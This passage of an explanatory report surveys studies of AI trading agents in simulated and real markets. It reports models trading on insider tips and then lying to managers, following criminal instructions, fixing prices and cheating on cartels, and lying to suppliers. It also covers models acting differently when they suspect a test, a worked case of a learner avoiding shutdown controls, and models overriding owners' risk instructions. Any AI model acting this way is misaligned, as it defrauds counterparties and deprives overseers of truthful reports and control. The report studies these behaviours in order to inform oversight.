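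However, the reward makes it doubtful that the agent discovered manipulation. As printed in the paper, it credits the agent with the price of every share it buys, although buying costs money. The agent was therefore rewarded for buying, and the rules forced it to sell at the end. When Tsaknaki and colleagues reversed the sign of that term, the agent sold first. They acknowledge that the form of the reward explains the direction of trading. The pump-and-dump may have resulted more from a faulty reward than from the agent recognising an opportunity in the market.

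### Planning agents and trend-followers

Trend-followers make pumping easier because they buy when a price has been rising, which pushes it up further. Tsaknaki and colleagues describe earlier work by Mizuta (2020) that used a genetic algorithm, a program that repeatedly selects the most successful strategies and varies them. In an artificial market that contained trend-followers, the program arrived at a pump-and-dump strategy.

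Dou, Goldstein and Ji studied whether several agents can manipulate prices together in *Financial Market Fragility in the Era of AI Planning*, a follow-up to their collusion paper. According to Goldstein, when an asset's fundamental value rose, the agents bought so much that the price went well above the new value. They then wound down their positions, and the price settled at its true level. They did this without communicating, and their profits came from trend-followers ("positive-feedback investors" in Knowledge at Wharton's *How AI Planning Could Create Financial Market Fragility*, 2026).

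In an invented example, only the agents know of good news that raises an asset's value from $100 to $110. They buy 1,000 shares at an average of $108, and their last purchases take the price to $112. Trend-followers notice the rise and buy the 1,000 shares from the agents at an average of $115. The price then falls back to $110, so the trend-followers lose an average of $5 a share.

| | Profit or loss |
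|:---|---:|
| Agents | +$7,000 |
| Traders who sold to the agents at $108 | −$2,000 |
| Trend-followers | −$5,000 |

The agents would have made the first $2,000 anyway by knowing the news and holding the shares until everyone else knew it too. The other $5,000 comes from the overshoot.

The agents in the earlier collusion experiments did not behave like this. Goldstein calls them reactive because they respond only to past outcomes. The new agents use what the researchers call AI planning, or coupled Q-learning, which gives the algorithm some structure for anticipating how events will develop. In the example, buying at $112 when the value is $110 makes sense only if the agent anticipates that trend-followers will pay $115 later.

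The designers of a planning agent give it a better way to look ahead, but they don't give it a scheme for manipulating prices. A firm would want better planning for ordinary reasons, such as selling a large order without pushing the price down much. The ability that helps an agent allow for its own price impact can also help it exploit that impact.

A group of agents faces a further problem, because each would like to sell at the peak before the others do. If one sells early, the price may fall before the rest can sell. According to Goldstein, the mechanism that sustains the scheme is similar to, but more complex than, the price-trigger punishments that sustained collusion at low noise. Tran and Yu's test could show whether the other agents respond when one sells early, and whether selling early is profitable.

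The scheme also works only if enough trend-followers keep buying after a rise. In a real market, people who repeatedly lost money this way might stop or switch to a different rule. Anyone else who knew the asset was worth $110 could sell at $115 and bring the price down sooner, so the agents must account for a large share of the informed trading, or at least face few informed traders willing to bet against them.

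Goldstein argues that experiments on algorithms are a better guide to real markets than experiments on people, because an algorithm doesn't behave differently just because it is in a laboratory. This is a good argument about the agents, but it doesn't apply to the simulated trend-followers, which stand in for real investors and are the source of the agents' profit.

If the result carries over, the harm goes beyond the trend-followers' losses. In the example, a $10 change in value causes the price to rise by at least $15 and then fall. Goldstein sees this extra volatility as a threat to market stability, and possibly a greater worry for regulators than the collusion in the earlier paper.

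### Manipulation in real markets

People have manipulated real markets in several of these ways. According to Shearer and colleagues, American and British regulators fined six banks more than $5 billion for manipulating foreign exchange rates. LIBOR, an interest-rate benchmark that supported more than $300 trillion of loans, was vulnerable because banks with a stake in the result reported the figures themselves. They could influence the benchmark without making a losing trade.

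Cartea and colleagues cite a study of Korean exchange records that identified individual traders. It found that spoofers earned substantial extra profits and tended to choose volatile shares in smaller companies. The success of these human traders shows that spoofing can be profitable outside simulations, at least in some markets.

None of the studies described here documents an agent that learned on its own to manipulate a real market. This is only mildly reassuring, because exchange records can show that someone placed and cancelled a series of large orders, but not whether a person wrote that strategy or an agent learned it.

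Training agents on replays of old prices may offer some protection against manipulation, because in a replay a spoof attracts no buyers and an overpriced purchase doesn't move the benchmark. An agent can learn these strategies only in a live market or in a simulator that reacts to its orders. Firms already have a good reason to build such simulators, because they help keep agents from learning to trade too much. But the more realistically a simulator reproduces other traders' reactions, the more easily an agent can learn to exploit them.

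## Could a trading agent develop abilities or aims that nobody gave it?

Agents trained only to trade have surprised researchers, for example by colluding and manipulating markets in simulations. In doing so, the agents found new ways to earn the reward they already had. An agent with an aim of its own would knowingly give up some of that reward to get something else. None of the trading experiments described so far produced such an agent.

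Language models can already plan, negotiate and write software before anyone uses them to trade, and they bring habits from training for other work. In simulations where they were told to make money, many lied, and some fixed prices or traded on inside information.

### Five explanations for unexpected behaviour

On 1 August 2012, the American trading firm Knight Capital lost $440 million in 45 minutes. According to Kumar (2016), in *AI Researcher Michael Wellman*, its new software activated a testing program instead of the live one, and that program sent millions of bad orders. The orders may have looked aggressive to other traders, but they came from a software fault and had no strategy behind them. Of the five examples here, this is the only one from a real market.

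A learning bias can also produce odd behaviour that is sometimes profitable. The simulated Q-learners, for example, profited from this when they stopped placing large orders after a few unlucky trades.

A trading agent can develop an unforeseen strategy by combining permitted actions in a sequence that nobody wrote. In Mizuta's artificial market, a genetic algorithm that selected for profit produced a pump-and-dump strategy.

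Some strategies lose money unless other traders respond to them, so they require planning around those responses. In the simulations Goldstein describes, agents bought an asset for more than it was worth, which is profitable only if trend-followers then buy it for even more.

Finally, an agent may act outside its task, for example by breaking into a news account and publishing a false report that moves a price. None of the trading studies described here found an agent doing anything like this. The nearest evidence comes from simulated businesses. In *Claude Coke*, Hollbeck, Peters and colleagues (2026) had language models run small companies, many of which went bankrupt. Pressure to recover losses could lead the agents to choose different tools, often harmful ones such as dark-web activities. However, the simulation provided these tools, so the agents did not have to find a way out of their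 assigned business by themselves.

An owner can often tell these explanations apart by experiment. A fault disappears when corrected code runs on the same data, and a learning bias disappears when the agent gets a better learning rule. If the agent is planning around other traders, its strategy should stop making money in a simulator where those traders don't react to it. Acting outside the task is harder to test for, because a simulator can include only the outside actions the owner has thought of.

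### Why more capable agents might go further

The computer scientist Michael Wellman, who worked on the simulations of spoofing and benchmark manipulation, described how far an agent might take one simple objective. His *Autonomous Agents in Financial Markets* (2016) starts with an agent that looks for arbitrage, which is profit from differences in the price of the same asset.

Suppose a share trades at $30 in one market and $32 in another. The least ambitious agent notices the gap, buys 1,000 shares at $30, sells them at $32 and makes $2,000 before costs. A more aggressive agent first places misleading orders to widen the gap. If they push the higher price to $33, it makes another $1,000. An agent with still more initiative could create gaps where none existed, by designing new financial instruments or splitting trading between markets, and at the extreme it would subvert the market itself.

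All of these agents have the same objective but differ in what they are able and allowed to do. An agent that has only exploited existing gaps may have had no other option, so its clean record is weak evidence about how it would behave after an upgrade. Simulated agents have already manipulated prices, but none of those described here has designed an instrument or subverted a market.

Steve Omohundro, another computer scientist, argued more broadly in 2008 that money and computing power usually help a system reach its goal, whatever that goal is, and that being switched off usually prevents it. A system that is good at working out consequences would therefore tend to gather resources and resist being stopped, even if its designers never mentioned either. A trading agent's objective is already to gather money, so resistance to being stopped would be the more surprising result.

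A Q-learning agent could develop that resistance if its training included stops that ended trading for good. Suppose the agent earns $10 a period and has a discount factor of 0.99. Its future profits are then worth 10 × 0.99/(1 − 0.99) = $990, so it would learn to give up as much as $990 of present profit to avoid such a stop.

That need not be bad. If the firm's controls stop any agent that places very large orders, the agent can protect its $990 by placing smaller ones, which is what the firm wanted. It becomes dangerous when the agent has a cheaper way to avoid the stop, such as splitting an order between two accounts so that neither half triggers the control. An agent that was never stopped in training would have no learned reason to avoid it. Omohundro's argument applies even without such experience, but only to an agent that can work out what being stopped would mean.

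Competition gives firms a reason to buy more capable agents anyway. Kumar writes that advanced AI can keep a firm in business, while the consequences for the rest of society are unclear. A firm that holds back bears the whole cost but gets only part of the benefit. The argument is sound, but professional trading firms have so far handed fewer decisions to agents than we would expect from it.

### What holds a trading agent back

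A learning agent can only take the actions available to it. Dou and colleagues' agents chose among 15 order sizes and remembered one past period. Nothing they observed represented an off switch and no order size would have disabled one, and longer training would not have changed either fact.

Agents also learn slowly from prices, because luck hides small differences in skill. If a new reasoning skill raised an agent's annual Sharpe ratio from 1.0 to 1.1, it would take about 400 years of returns for the improvement to equal two standard errors. Profit from one market's history is therefore a poor training signal for anything subtle. High-frequency traders get much faster feedback, but mostly about the next few seconds. A simulator can supply unlimited data, but an agent can learn from it only about things the simulator's designers included.

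A trading agent is also limited by its capital. A $10,000 account that grows by 1% a month, an excellent record, needs almost 39 years to reach $1 million, and growth gets harder as larger orders move prices against the agent. Most agents in Barton and colleagues' real-money contest lost money, and agents have struggled outside trading too. In *Make Me a Million-Bench*, a contest run by the AI safety testing company Andon Labs, models invent businesses and try to make a profit in the real world. Eight of these businesses had made 11 sales and lost $1,142 between them.

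The limit on capital is weaker for an agent that starts with a large fund's money, and the limits on actions and learning are weaker for one that did not learn its abilities from trading.

### Abilities that come from elsewhere

A language model can already reason, write code and persuade people when its owner connects it to a brokerage account. The weak signals in price data didn't limit these abilities, because the model didn't learn them from that data.

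Such agents may also have far more than 15 actions. *SoK* (Mao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes language-model agents that control digital wallets and make transactions without a person approving each one. At the highest of the paper's four levels of autonomy, people set only broad goals and constraints. A payment system called x402 lets an agent pay for data and computing power as it needs them. An agent can therefore buy the resources in Omohundro's argument, up to the amount in its wallet. A draft standard for the Ethereum blockchain, ERC-8004, would add spending limits and a way to revoke an agent's authority.

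General training gives a trading agent habits as well as abilities. Developers train language models first to predict likely text and then to give answers people prefer. *Evaluating LLMs in Finance Requires Explicit Bias Consideration* (2026) argues that both stages favour answers that sound plausible and confident, whereas an investor needs to know how uncertain a forecast is and whether a trade breaks a rule.

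Caution is another habit that models can pick up in training. *AI as Decision-Maker* (2024) found that alignment, the training meant to make models safe and ethical, increased their risk aversion when they divided money between an American share-index fund and ten-year government notes. Telling the models to treat risk differently did not easily override this. The tests used models from 2024 or earlier, so the size of the effect may have changed.

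In the evidence on investing, this is the closest thing to an aim that nobody assigned. The agent gives up returns its owner asked for because of a preference it acquired elsewhere. Owners could easily mistake this caution for prudence unless someone compares the portfolio with the instructions.

### Insider trading under pressure

In 2023, Scheurer, Balesni and Hobbhahn had a language model manage a simulated portfolio and gave it a tip, unavailable to other investors, about a lucrative trade. The prompts indicated that management disapproved of insider trading. *I'm Sorry Dave* (2025), a paper on insider risks from AI, recounts that the model traded on the tip and then consistently hid the real reason from its manager.

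*When Agents Collude* (Onyame, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports a version of this experiment on seven open models from the Llama, Gemma and DeepSeek families. These are newer than the models of 2023 but much weaker than the leading ones of late 2026. Each model received a private tip that a company was about to merge, along with a public recommendation to hold the company's shares. It decided whether to trade and reported its reasons. If the report was deceptive, the manager then asked the model directly whether it had known about the merger. None of the prompts included an instruction to use the tip or hide it.

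Onyame and colleagues combined four sets of instructions, from ethical to ruthless, with five kinds of pressure. They ran each combination 100 times per model, for a total of 14,000 runs with single agents. They ran another 14,000 with teams of three, in which one agent gathered information, one recommended a strategy and one made the trade. The table gives the share of runs in which the agent or team traded on the tip.

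| Pressure in the scenario | Single agent | Team of three |
|:---|---:|---:|
| Threat to survival | 41.5% | 95.6% |
| Low risk of detection | 45.4% | 67.5% |
| Weak earlier refusal | 35.0% | 57.0% |
| Strong earlier refusal | 33.1% | 59.7% |
| High risk of detection | 22.1% | 61.5% |
| All runs | 35.4% | 68.2% |

A high risk of detection halved the rate for single agents compared with a low risk, but barely reduced it for teams. The instructions had an even larger effect. Single agents traded on the tip, hid it and then lied directly to the manager in 7% of runs with ethical instructions and 60% with ruthless ones. For teams, the figures were 37% and 83%.

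Ethical instructions worked badly for teams under threat. When the prompt contained both the instructions and the threat, teams kept up the deception in 80% of runs, compared with about 9% for single agents. Onyame and colleagues attribute the difference to coordination, but the division of labour may explain part of it. The information agent's role was to pass on relevant signals, both public and private, and a tip forwarded as part of that job may seem approved for use.

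Agents that traded on the tip filed a deceptive report about 91% of the time, whether they worked alone or in teams, and at least 96% of the deceptive agents stuck to their story when the manager asked. Pressure therefore changed how often agents broke the rule much more than how often they covered it up. A firm that relies on an agent's own account of its trades would get the least reliable reports about trades that break the rules, which are the ones that matter most.

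*I'm Sorry Dave* suggests how the original result could have come about without any intent to deceive. Most people would see that management's disapproval means they shouldn't make the trade. A language model may treat it as one more fact in the prompt, with no bearing on the goal of making money. This explains the trade better than the lie, because a model that had missed the importance of management's disapproval would have had no reason to hide what it did. In one of Onyame and colleagues' runs, Llama-3.1-70B wrote in its private reasoning, "I therefore need to formulate a deceptive response", and then told its manager that the timing had been fortunate.

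That still doesn't show that the model wanted money or feared dismissal. It may have been continuing a familiar story about a trader with a secret. Onyame and colleagues tried to reduce the deception, and their results suggest a general habit of concealment. Training the models on examples of honesty unrelated to insider trading cut sustained deception by single agents from 31% of runs to 16%. A further stage, in which a smaller honesty-trained model guided each model's own answers, cut it to 6%. The training also made the models less likely to use the tip.

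Some models will break the law if their instructions call for it. *I must delete the evidence* (2026) placed 16 models in a company and told them to protect its profitability. Twelve followed criminal instructions in at least half of the experiments, and seven did so every time. Claude Sonnet 3.5, Claude Sonnet 4, o3 and GPT-5.2 resisted. This is evidence that models can be too obedient rather than that they develop their own aims. The researchers developed the scenario on Gemini 2.5 Flash, which had already covered up fraud and violence in early trials, so the rates don't show how often models would do this in ordinary work.

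### Running a business for a simulated year

An insider-trading test lasts a few messages and presents one temptation, but Andon Labs has also studied what models do when they have a simulated year to make money and can choose their own methods. In *Vending-Bench* (2025), a model starts with $500, pays $2 a day to operate a vending machine, and decides what to stock and what to charge. *Vending-Bench 2* scores models on their bank balance at the end of the year, so money made by lying raises the score as much as any other money.

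In a competitive version, the Arena, several models run vending machines at the same location and can email one another. *Клод Опус 5 став "безжальним", керуючи торговельним автоматом* (Сизов, 2026) describes a July game in which the models were paying $1.50 a bottle for drinks. GPT-5.6 Sol proposed that nobody sell below $2.15, and when the others agreed, it cut its own price to $2.14. Claude Opus 5's water sales fell to zero overnight. Opus 5 then matched the new price, and Sol asked the simulated management to punish Opus 5 for breaking the agreement.

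Unlike the Q-learners, these models proposed a cartel in words, and one also planned how to cheat on it. Opus 5's response is less revealing, because an ordinary competitor would have matched the price too. Management answered every complaint by saying it might or might not act, and it never did.

Some model versions fixed prices much more often than others. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reports that Claude Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs of the company's other business simulations. Claude Opus 4.8 did so in 4 of 12, according to NeuronFeed's *claude fable 5 shows increased deception and price fixing*. If both models were equally inclined to form cartels, a gap that large would still appear by chance about one time in ten.

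Two later models differ more clearly. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Opus 5 proposed or joined a cartel in all six of its Arena games, while its successor, Opus 5.5, considered collusion about thirty times and rejected it every time. Both models had the same goal, to make money, so the difference probably comes from how Anthropic trained them, although they also faced different rivals.

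Opus 5.5 still lied to suppliers. In one run it was paying $1.35 for a can of soda but told a competing supplier that it paid $1.00, and the new supplier matched the invented price. Andon Labs counts a false statement as a lie only if the true figure was in the model's context at the time, or if the model's reasoning shows that it made the number up on purpose. The lies it reports are therefore unlikely to be honest mistakes.

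Lying was not necessary for high profits. GPT-6 Astra never lied and earned the most, with an average final balance of $15,515. GPT-6 Sol lied and earned $14,428, Grok 4.7 lied and earned $10,537, and Opus 5.5 earned $9,235. But honesty did not guarantee success. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* found no deception by Opus 4.8, which did much worse than its predecessors and fell for scam suppliers.

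The Arena might encourage misconduct because models can contact their rivals, nobody enforces the rules, and the prompt adds pressure. A web page about the company, *Andon Labs*, describes a version for Claude Mythos Preview that threatened underperforming agents with shutdown. An agent that sends anonymous orders to an exchange has no supplier to mislead or rival to email. But if its owner gave it an email account for research, it could use the account to propose a cartel.

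### What role-play leaves uncertain

Models often detect that these businesses are not real. NeuronFeed reports that Fable 5 called price-fixing "unethical and illegal, even in a simulation", then fixed prices anyway, calling it "market stabilization". A model might break rules in a simulation because it expects nobody to be hurt, or follow them because it expects someone to be watching. The same test could therefore overstate misconduct in one model and understate it in another.

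There is some evidence of the second effect. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) put Claude Fable 5.2 in an environment that tempted it to take a forbidden shortcut, which it took in 34% of runs. When the prompt began by saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour, the rate fell to 7%. The same sentence barely affected Fable 5.1, whose rate went from 57% to 53%. These results come from one environment that did not involve trading.

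Suspecting a test can also change how a model trades. According to 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), Fable 5.2 recognised Vending-Bench and recalled that its designers had given every product a price elasticity, a reference price and a base level of sales, as the original paper describes. It suspected that a supplier's bankruptcy was a trap and that its trading partners were fake. It placed only small orders, missed the wholesale discounts and finished twelfth. Its low balance may therefore reflect its distrust of the test more than its ability to run a real shop.

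Real-world trials have so far shown a different weakness. In 2025, Anthropic described how a modified version of Claude ran a small shop in the company's San Francisco office. The shop lost money, partly because employees talked the model into selling them tungsten cubes at a substantial loss. That model was much weaker than those of late 2026, and its customers were tricking it for fun. But people who respond in ways no designer planned are hard to simulate. A real supplier can check a quoted price, remember a lie and refuse the next order. If simulated suppliers do this less often than real ones, the simulation will make lying look more profitable than it is.

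## What happens when many similar agents trade at once?

Testing one agent by itself can't show what will happen when many agents respond to the same prices, or to each other's orders. In the flash crash of 6 May 2010, American share prices collapsed and mostly recovered in little more than half an hour. The trading programs involved followed fixed rules and did not learn, and as far as anyone has shown, each did what its owner had designed it to do.

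### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

Staff of two American regulators, the SEC for securities and the CFTC for futures, investigated the crash together. Their findings are on the CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events* page, and *The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, quotes them at length.

The crash began in the market for E-minis, futures contracts on the S&P 500 that were then worth a little over $50,000 each. Investors were already nervous about the European debt crisis (Rooney, 2010, *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'*). At 2:32 p.m., a mutual fund company started selling 75,000 contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect its shareholdings against a fall. The company had set its algorithm to sell 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time. The sale took about 20 minutes. According to MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm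 for flash crash* (2010), an earlier sale of the same size by the same company had taken more than five hours.

High-frequency traders were among the first buyers. WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash* reports that they absorbed the selling for nine minutes and then sold aggressively for three. Other traders bought the cheap futures and sold either the matching shares or SPY, a fund that tracks the same index. This spread the fall to the stock market.

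The worst moments came just after 2:45. According to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*, high-frequency traders traded more than 27,000 contracts in 14 seconds, passing the same positions back and forth, but bought only about 200 more than they sold. The price fell another 1.7%. By 2:45:28, buy orders for fewer than 1,050 contracts remained, less than 1% of the number at the start of the day. An automatic safeguard paused trading for five seconds. By then, the E-mini had fallen 5% and SPY 6%.

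E-mini prices steadied after the pause and soon began to rise, but many individual shares kept falling. This was partly because of stop-loss orders, which sell a share automatically once its price drops to a set level. Between 2:40 and 3:00, more than 20,000 trades in over 300 shares and funds took place at prices at least 60% away from their 2:40 levels. By 3:08, most prices were back near where they had started. The Dow Jones index of large companies, which had fallen by almost 1,000 points, closed down 348 points.

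The fund company's algorithm sold more when trading volume was high, but much of that volume came from the same contracts changing hands repeatedly. High-frequency traders traded 27,000 contracts while buying only 200 net. At a rate of 9% of volume, their trading would call for about 2,400 more sales. An algorithm that allowed for its own price impact, as Almgren and Chriss's does, might have sold more slowly.

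The exchange objected to the focus on one seller, whose contracts made up 1.3% of the day's volume and less than 9% of the volume during the sale. The timing gives this objection some support. The algorithm had sold about 35,000 contracts by 2:45, so it must have sold the other 40,000 in the next seven minutes or so, while the price was recovering. Its selling therefore can't explain the crash without the disappearance of buyers.

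But trading volume exaggerates how much the market could absorb. Kirilenko and colleagues examined four days of E-mini trades and identified the accounts that usually bought and resold within the day. Together, those accounts never held more than 6,000 contracts, less than a tenth of what the company was selling.

Kirilenko and colleagues also found that high-frequency traders did not change how they traded as prices fell. In an earlier draft, *The Flash Crash* (2010), Kirilenko, Samadi and colleagues had concluded that these traders made the fall worse. Both findings can be true, because buying contracts and reselling them within seconds does little harm when other buyers are waiting but adds to the selling when there are none.

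### How correct orders can overshoot

Similar agents can destabilise a price even when their information is correct. Suppose a share trades at $100 but is worth $120, and each order an agent places closes a tenth of the remaining gap. Trading alone, the agent would move the price to $102, then $103.80, and so on towards $120. The result changes if several such agents see the same price and place their orders before seeing each other's.

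| Agents acting at once | Price after their orders | Remaining error |
|---:|---:|:---|
| 1 | $102 | $18 too low |
| 10 | $120 | none |
| 15 | $130 | $10 too high |
| 25 | $150 | $30 too high |

With 25 agents, the next round of orders would push the price down to $75, and each swing would be 50% larger than the last until the agents ran out of money or shares. Yet each agent's rule works well when it trades alone. Agents that trained together might learn to place smaller orders, but an agent that trained on a replay of old prices would have no reason to.

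### Errors that don't cancel out

The average of many people's guesses is often better than a single guess because guesses that are too high offset guesses that are too low. Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, asked whether the same is true of language models that trade. They split each agent's order into two parts. One is proportional to the gap between value and price, so it pushes the price towards value. The rest depends on factors such as recent trends, news and the agent's remaining cash. "Error" here means this second part, although it can be a reasonable response to something other than the gap.

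Suppose there are N agents, each agent's error has variance σ², and any two errors have correlation ρ. The average error is the sum of the errors divided by N, so its variance is:

[ N × σ² + N(N − 1) × ρσ² ] / N²

The first term in the brackets adds up the agents' own variances, and the second adds up the covariances between them. Rearranging gives:

(1 − ρ)σ² / N + ρσ²

The first part shrinks as the number of agents grows, but the second part stays the same and sets a floor on the variance. In Ross and colleagues' data, a single model's variance was 0.021 and the floor was 0.010, which implies a correlation of about 0.48.

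| Number of models | Variance of average error if errors were independent | Variance with the measured floor |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 0.0210 | 0.0210 |
| 2 | 0.0105 | 0.0155 |
| 8 | 0.0026 | 0.0114 |
| 100 | 0.0002 | 0.0101 |

Even an unlimited number of these models would average out errors no better than about two independent ones.

To estimate the correlation, Ross and colleagues gave seven models the same 64 trading scenarios, which varied the gap between price and value, the recent trend, volatility and analysts' views. They compared the models' errors in all 21 pairs. Pairs of more capable models, as ranked by two general tests unrelated to trading, made more similar errors. Having the same developer made no significant difference.

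The evidence for this link with capability is limited. The 21 pairs come from only seven models, so they are not independent observations. Some of the correlation may reflect good judgement, since two capable models may read the same analyst's view in the same sensible way. Weaker models may answer more erratically, which would lower their correlation with any model.

A higher correlation also doesn't always raise the floor, which is ρ multiplied by σ². If better models raised ρ from 0.4 to 0.5 but cut σ² from 0.03 to 0.02, the floor would fall from 0.012 to 0.010. Ross and colleagues show that ρ rises with capability, but not that σ² stays high enough for the floor to rise too.

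### Good information and false commentary

Ross and colleagues next put language-model agents in a simulated market with noise traders and a market maker. The asset's value started at $100, rose to $120 a third of the way through and fell to $90 after two-thirds. The agents saw a slightly noisy estimate of this value. For all three models tested, the price stayed closer to the asset's value as agents replaced more of the noise traders.

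When agents made up the whole market apart from the market maker, the average pricing error was $1.33 with Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite, $1.69 with Claude Haiku 4.5 and $2.10 with Claude Sonnet 4.6. The least capable of the three had the smallest error because it traded most heavily on a given gap. In this simulation, the price moves with the average order rather than the total, so adding agents can't cause the kind of overshoot that the 25 agents caused in the invented example.

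In another experiment, every agent also received the same eight pieces of market commentary each round. When the commentary was ordinary and mixed, the agents still priced the asset better than noise traders did. In a second version, the agents read in all eight pieces that the displayed value was 25–30% too high and that they should trade on a lower figure. When the true value was $120, an agent that believed this would estimate it at $92 to $96 and sell at $100 when it should have bought.

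When only these agents traded, the average pricing error was five to seven times as large as when only noise traders did. Under ordinary commentary, every order pushed the price towards value. Under the false commentary, the share of orders that did so fell to 68% for the Gemini model, 54% for Haiku and 42% for Sonnet.

This was a severe test because the commentary included an instruction and the agents had no independent way to check the value. Each result came from just three runs. The experiment shows how much damage a false claim can do once the agents accept it, but it gives little evidence of how often they would accept one in a real market, where they could consult other sources.

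Using models from different developers would not remove the problem, because they would all receive the same commentary. Ross and colleagues distinguish errors shared within a model family from errors shared by every agent, and mixing families reduces only the first kind. In their simulation, the errors shared by every agent came mainly from identical starting portfolios, which made agents run out of cash or shares at similar times. Real accounts have different holdings, so this source of correlation should be weaker outside the simulation.

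### Following the crowd

Traders can also end up all buying or all selling because they copy one another. In the Federal Reserve working paper *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, Hansen and Lee (2025) tested whether language models do this. They repeated an experiment first run with 32 finance professionals in London, using four models instead.

In the experiment, an asset is worth either 0 or 100, with equal probability. Eight traders act one after another. Each sees the earlier trades and receives a private signal, white or blue, that is correct with 70% probability. The price adjusts after each trade.

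In one of the two main versions, the price fully reflects earlier trades, so a trader always does best by following its own signal. In the other, the market maker thinks there is probably no news and adjusts the price slowly, so copying earlier traders is sometimes more profitable.

| Share of decisions | People | Models |
|:---|---:|---:|
| Price adjusts fully: buy on a good signal, sell on a bad one | 46% | 61% |
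| Price adjusts fully: same trade whatever the signal | 19% | 9% |
| Price adjusts slowly: buy on a good signal, sell on a bad one | 51% | 97% |
| Price adjusts slowly: same trade whatever the signal | 12% | 0% |

The models never followed the crowd in either version, even though doing so would have been the best choice in 37% of their decisions when the price adjusted slowly. The 9% that ignored their signal in the first version all traded against the crowd.

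The models' written reasoning suggests that they avoided herding partly by overlooking useful information. In nearly two-thirds of decisions, they valued the asset using only their own signal. Suppose the first two traders buy and the price rises to 84. A third trader with a good signal should value the asset at about 93, but a model that ignores the earlier trades values it at 70 and sells.

The models did herd if the prompt specified when copying was the better choice. In the version with slow price adjustment, they then followed the crowd in 47% of decisions, and their average expected payoff rose from 3.8 to 15 units of the experiment's currency. But models told only to act as professional traders maximising their firm's profits behaved much like those given the original prompt.

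Changing the colours of the signals produced a different kind of shared failure. When red meant good news and green meant bad news, Claude 3.5 Sonnet traded in the wrong direction every time, even though the instructions explained the colours. Amazon's Nova Pro mostly traded correctly, and the newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet was unaffected. If every agent in a market had run on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, they would all have made the same mistake at once, so a mix of models would have helped here.

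### Leaving a fund before the others do

An investor deciding whether to leave a fund has to consider what other investors will do, because a fund that sells assets in a hurry gets a poor price for them. Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues, in *Ex Machina*, a European Central Bank working paper, simulated a fund with 50 investors. Twenty always stay, and the other 30 are AI agents that choose between taking $1 now and waiting. The fund has to sell $1.25 of assets to pay out each $1. If W investors leave, each one who stays receives:

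2θ × (50 − 1.25W) / (50 − W)

Here θ measures the strength of the fund's investments on a scale from 0 to 1. If θ is 0.6, staying pays $1.20 when nobody leaves, $1 when 20 others leave and $0.79 when all 29 others leave. An agent should therefore stay only if it expects fewer than 20 others to leave. Leaving is always better when θ is below 0.5, and staying is always better when θ is above about 0.77.

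Anand and colleagues tested Q-learners, which practised for 500,000 rounds, and agents running on the language model DeepSeek-R1, which read the rules and decided once. Both kinds chose correctly when one choice was always better. When neither was always better, the Q-learners all switched from leaving to staying at the same θ, about 0.56. The language-model agents made different choices even though they had identical prompts. Some expected the other agents to stay, some assumed an even split, and some prepared for the worst.

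The results changed when the fund could default. With θ at 0.8, for example, the fund earned its full return 80% of the time and nothing otherwise, which left the average return unchanged. The language-model agents reasoned about averages and behaved almost exactly as before. The Q-learners left far more often, even when staying was better regardless of what the others did.

A run of bad luck can cause this. Suppose everyone stays at θ = 0.8, and an agent's table has the correct value for staying, $1.60. At the simulation's learning rate of 0.1, each default cuts that value by 10%. After five defaults in a row, it is $0.94, less than the $1 from leaving, so the agent leaves. The chance of five defaults in a row is only about 1 in 3,000, but such a run is almost certain to happen over 500,000 rounds. After that, the learning bias that made Dou and colleagues' agents give up on large orders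 makes the agent unlikely to come back.

That bias raised the agents' profits in Dou and colleagues' market, but here it lowers them. If all 30 agents leave at θ = 0.8, each gets $1 instead of an average of $1.60. The 20 investors who stay also average only $1. A default hits everyone who stayed in that round, so having many agents doesn't average out the bad luck. Each agent that leaves also makes staying less profitable for the rest.

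Smaller losses made the Q-learners less likely to leave. When a default paid $0.75 instead of nothing, with the average return held constant, they started staying at a value of θ about 0.2 lower. A lower learning rate only delayed the withdrawals.

In a further test, each agent received its own imprecise estimate of θ. This helped the language-model agents coordinate. Each expected the others to leave if their estimates fell below a cut-off, and they used nearly the cut-off that theory predicts. The Q-learners left more often than theory predicts. When Q-learners with pessimistic estimates left, the payoff for staying fell, and some of the others learned to leave too.

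### Holding out for another cent

A market can also work badly because agents are slow to trade. In *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs*, Struski, Swistak and colleagues (2026) repeated a 1962 experiment by the economist Vernon Smith, in which people quickly found the competitive price without knowing what it was.

The market has 11 buyers, each with a maximum price, and 11 sellers, each with a minimum. These limits run from $0.75 to $3.25 in steps of 25 cents, and each agent knows only its own. In theory, the market settles at six trades a round at $2 each, for a total gain of $7.50. Struski and colleagues ran ten simulations of five rounds with each of three models, and told the agents to maximise their profit.

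| Traders | Price dispersion, round 1 | Price dispersion, round 5 | Trades, round 5 | Share of possible gains, round 5 |
|:---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| People (Smith) | 11.8% | 3.5% | 6 | not reported |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 27.6% | 11.7% | 6.2 | 91% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 24.7% | 28.1% | 4.1 | 72% |
| GPT-5.4 | 20.1% | 15.6% | 3.5 | 67% |

Price dispersion measures how far trade prices typically were from $2. It fell fairly steadily among people and with GPT-5.4 mini, but not with the two larger models.

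Most agents improved on the best offer by one cent at a time. GPT-5.4 agents usually refused to trade until the gap between the best buying and selling prices had almost closed. If buyers offer $1.50 and sellers ask $2.50, closing the gap takes about 100 one-cent steps. A round ended after 300 turns, so there would be time for only about three such trades. Each agent protected its own profit on a possible trade, but together the agents gave up about a third of the available gains.

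The limit on turns probably accounts for some of the difference, since slow agents might have made more trades with more time. The comparison with people also rests on a single session from 1962. But limited intelligence is unlikely to be the main problem, because the smallest model did best. Gode and Sunder's random bidders did nearly as well as people in a broadly similar experiment. A random bidder sometimes makes a generous offer by accident, and someone else accepts it.

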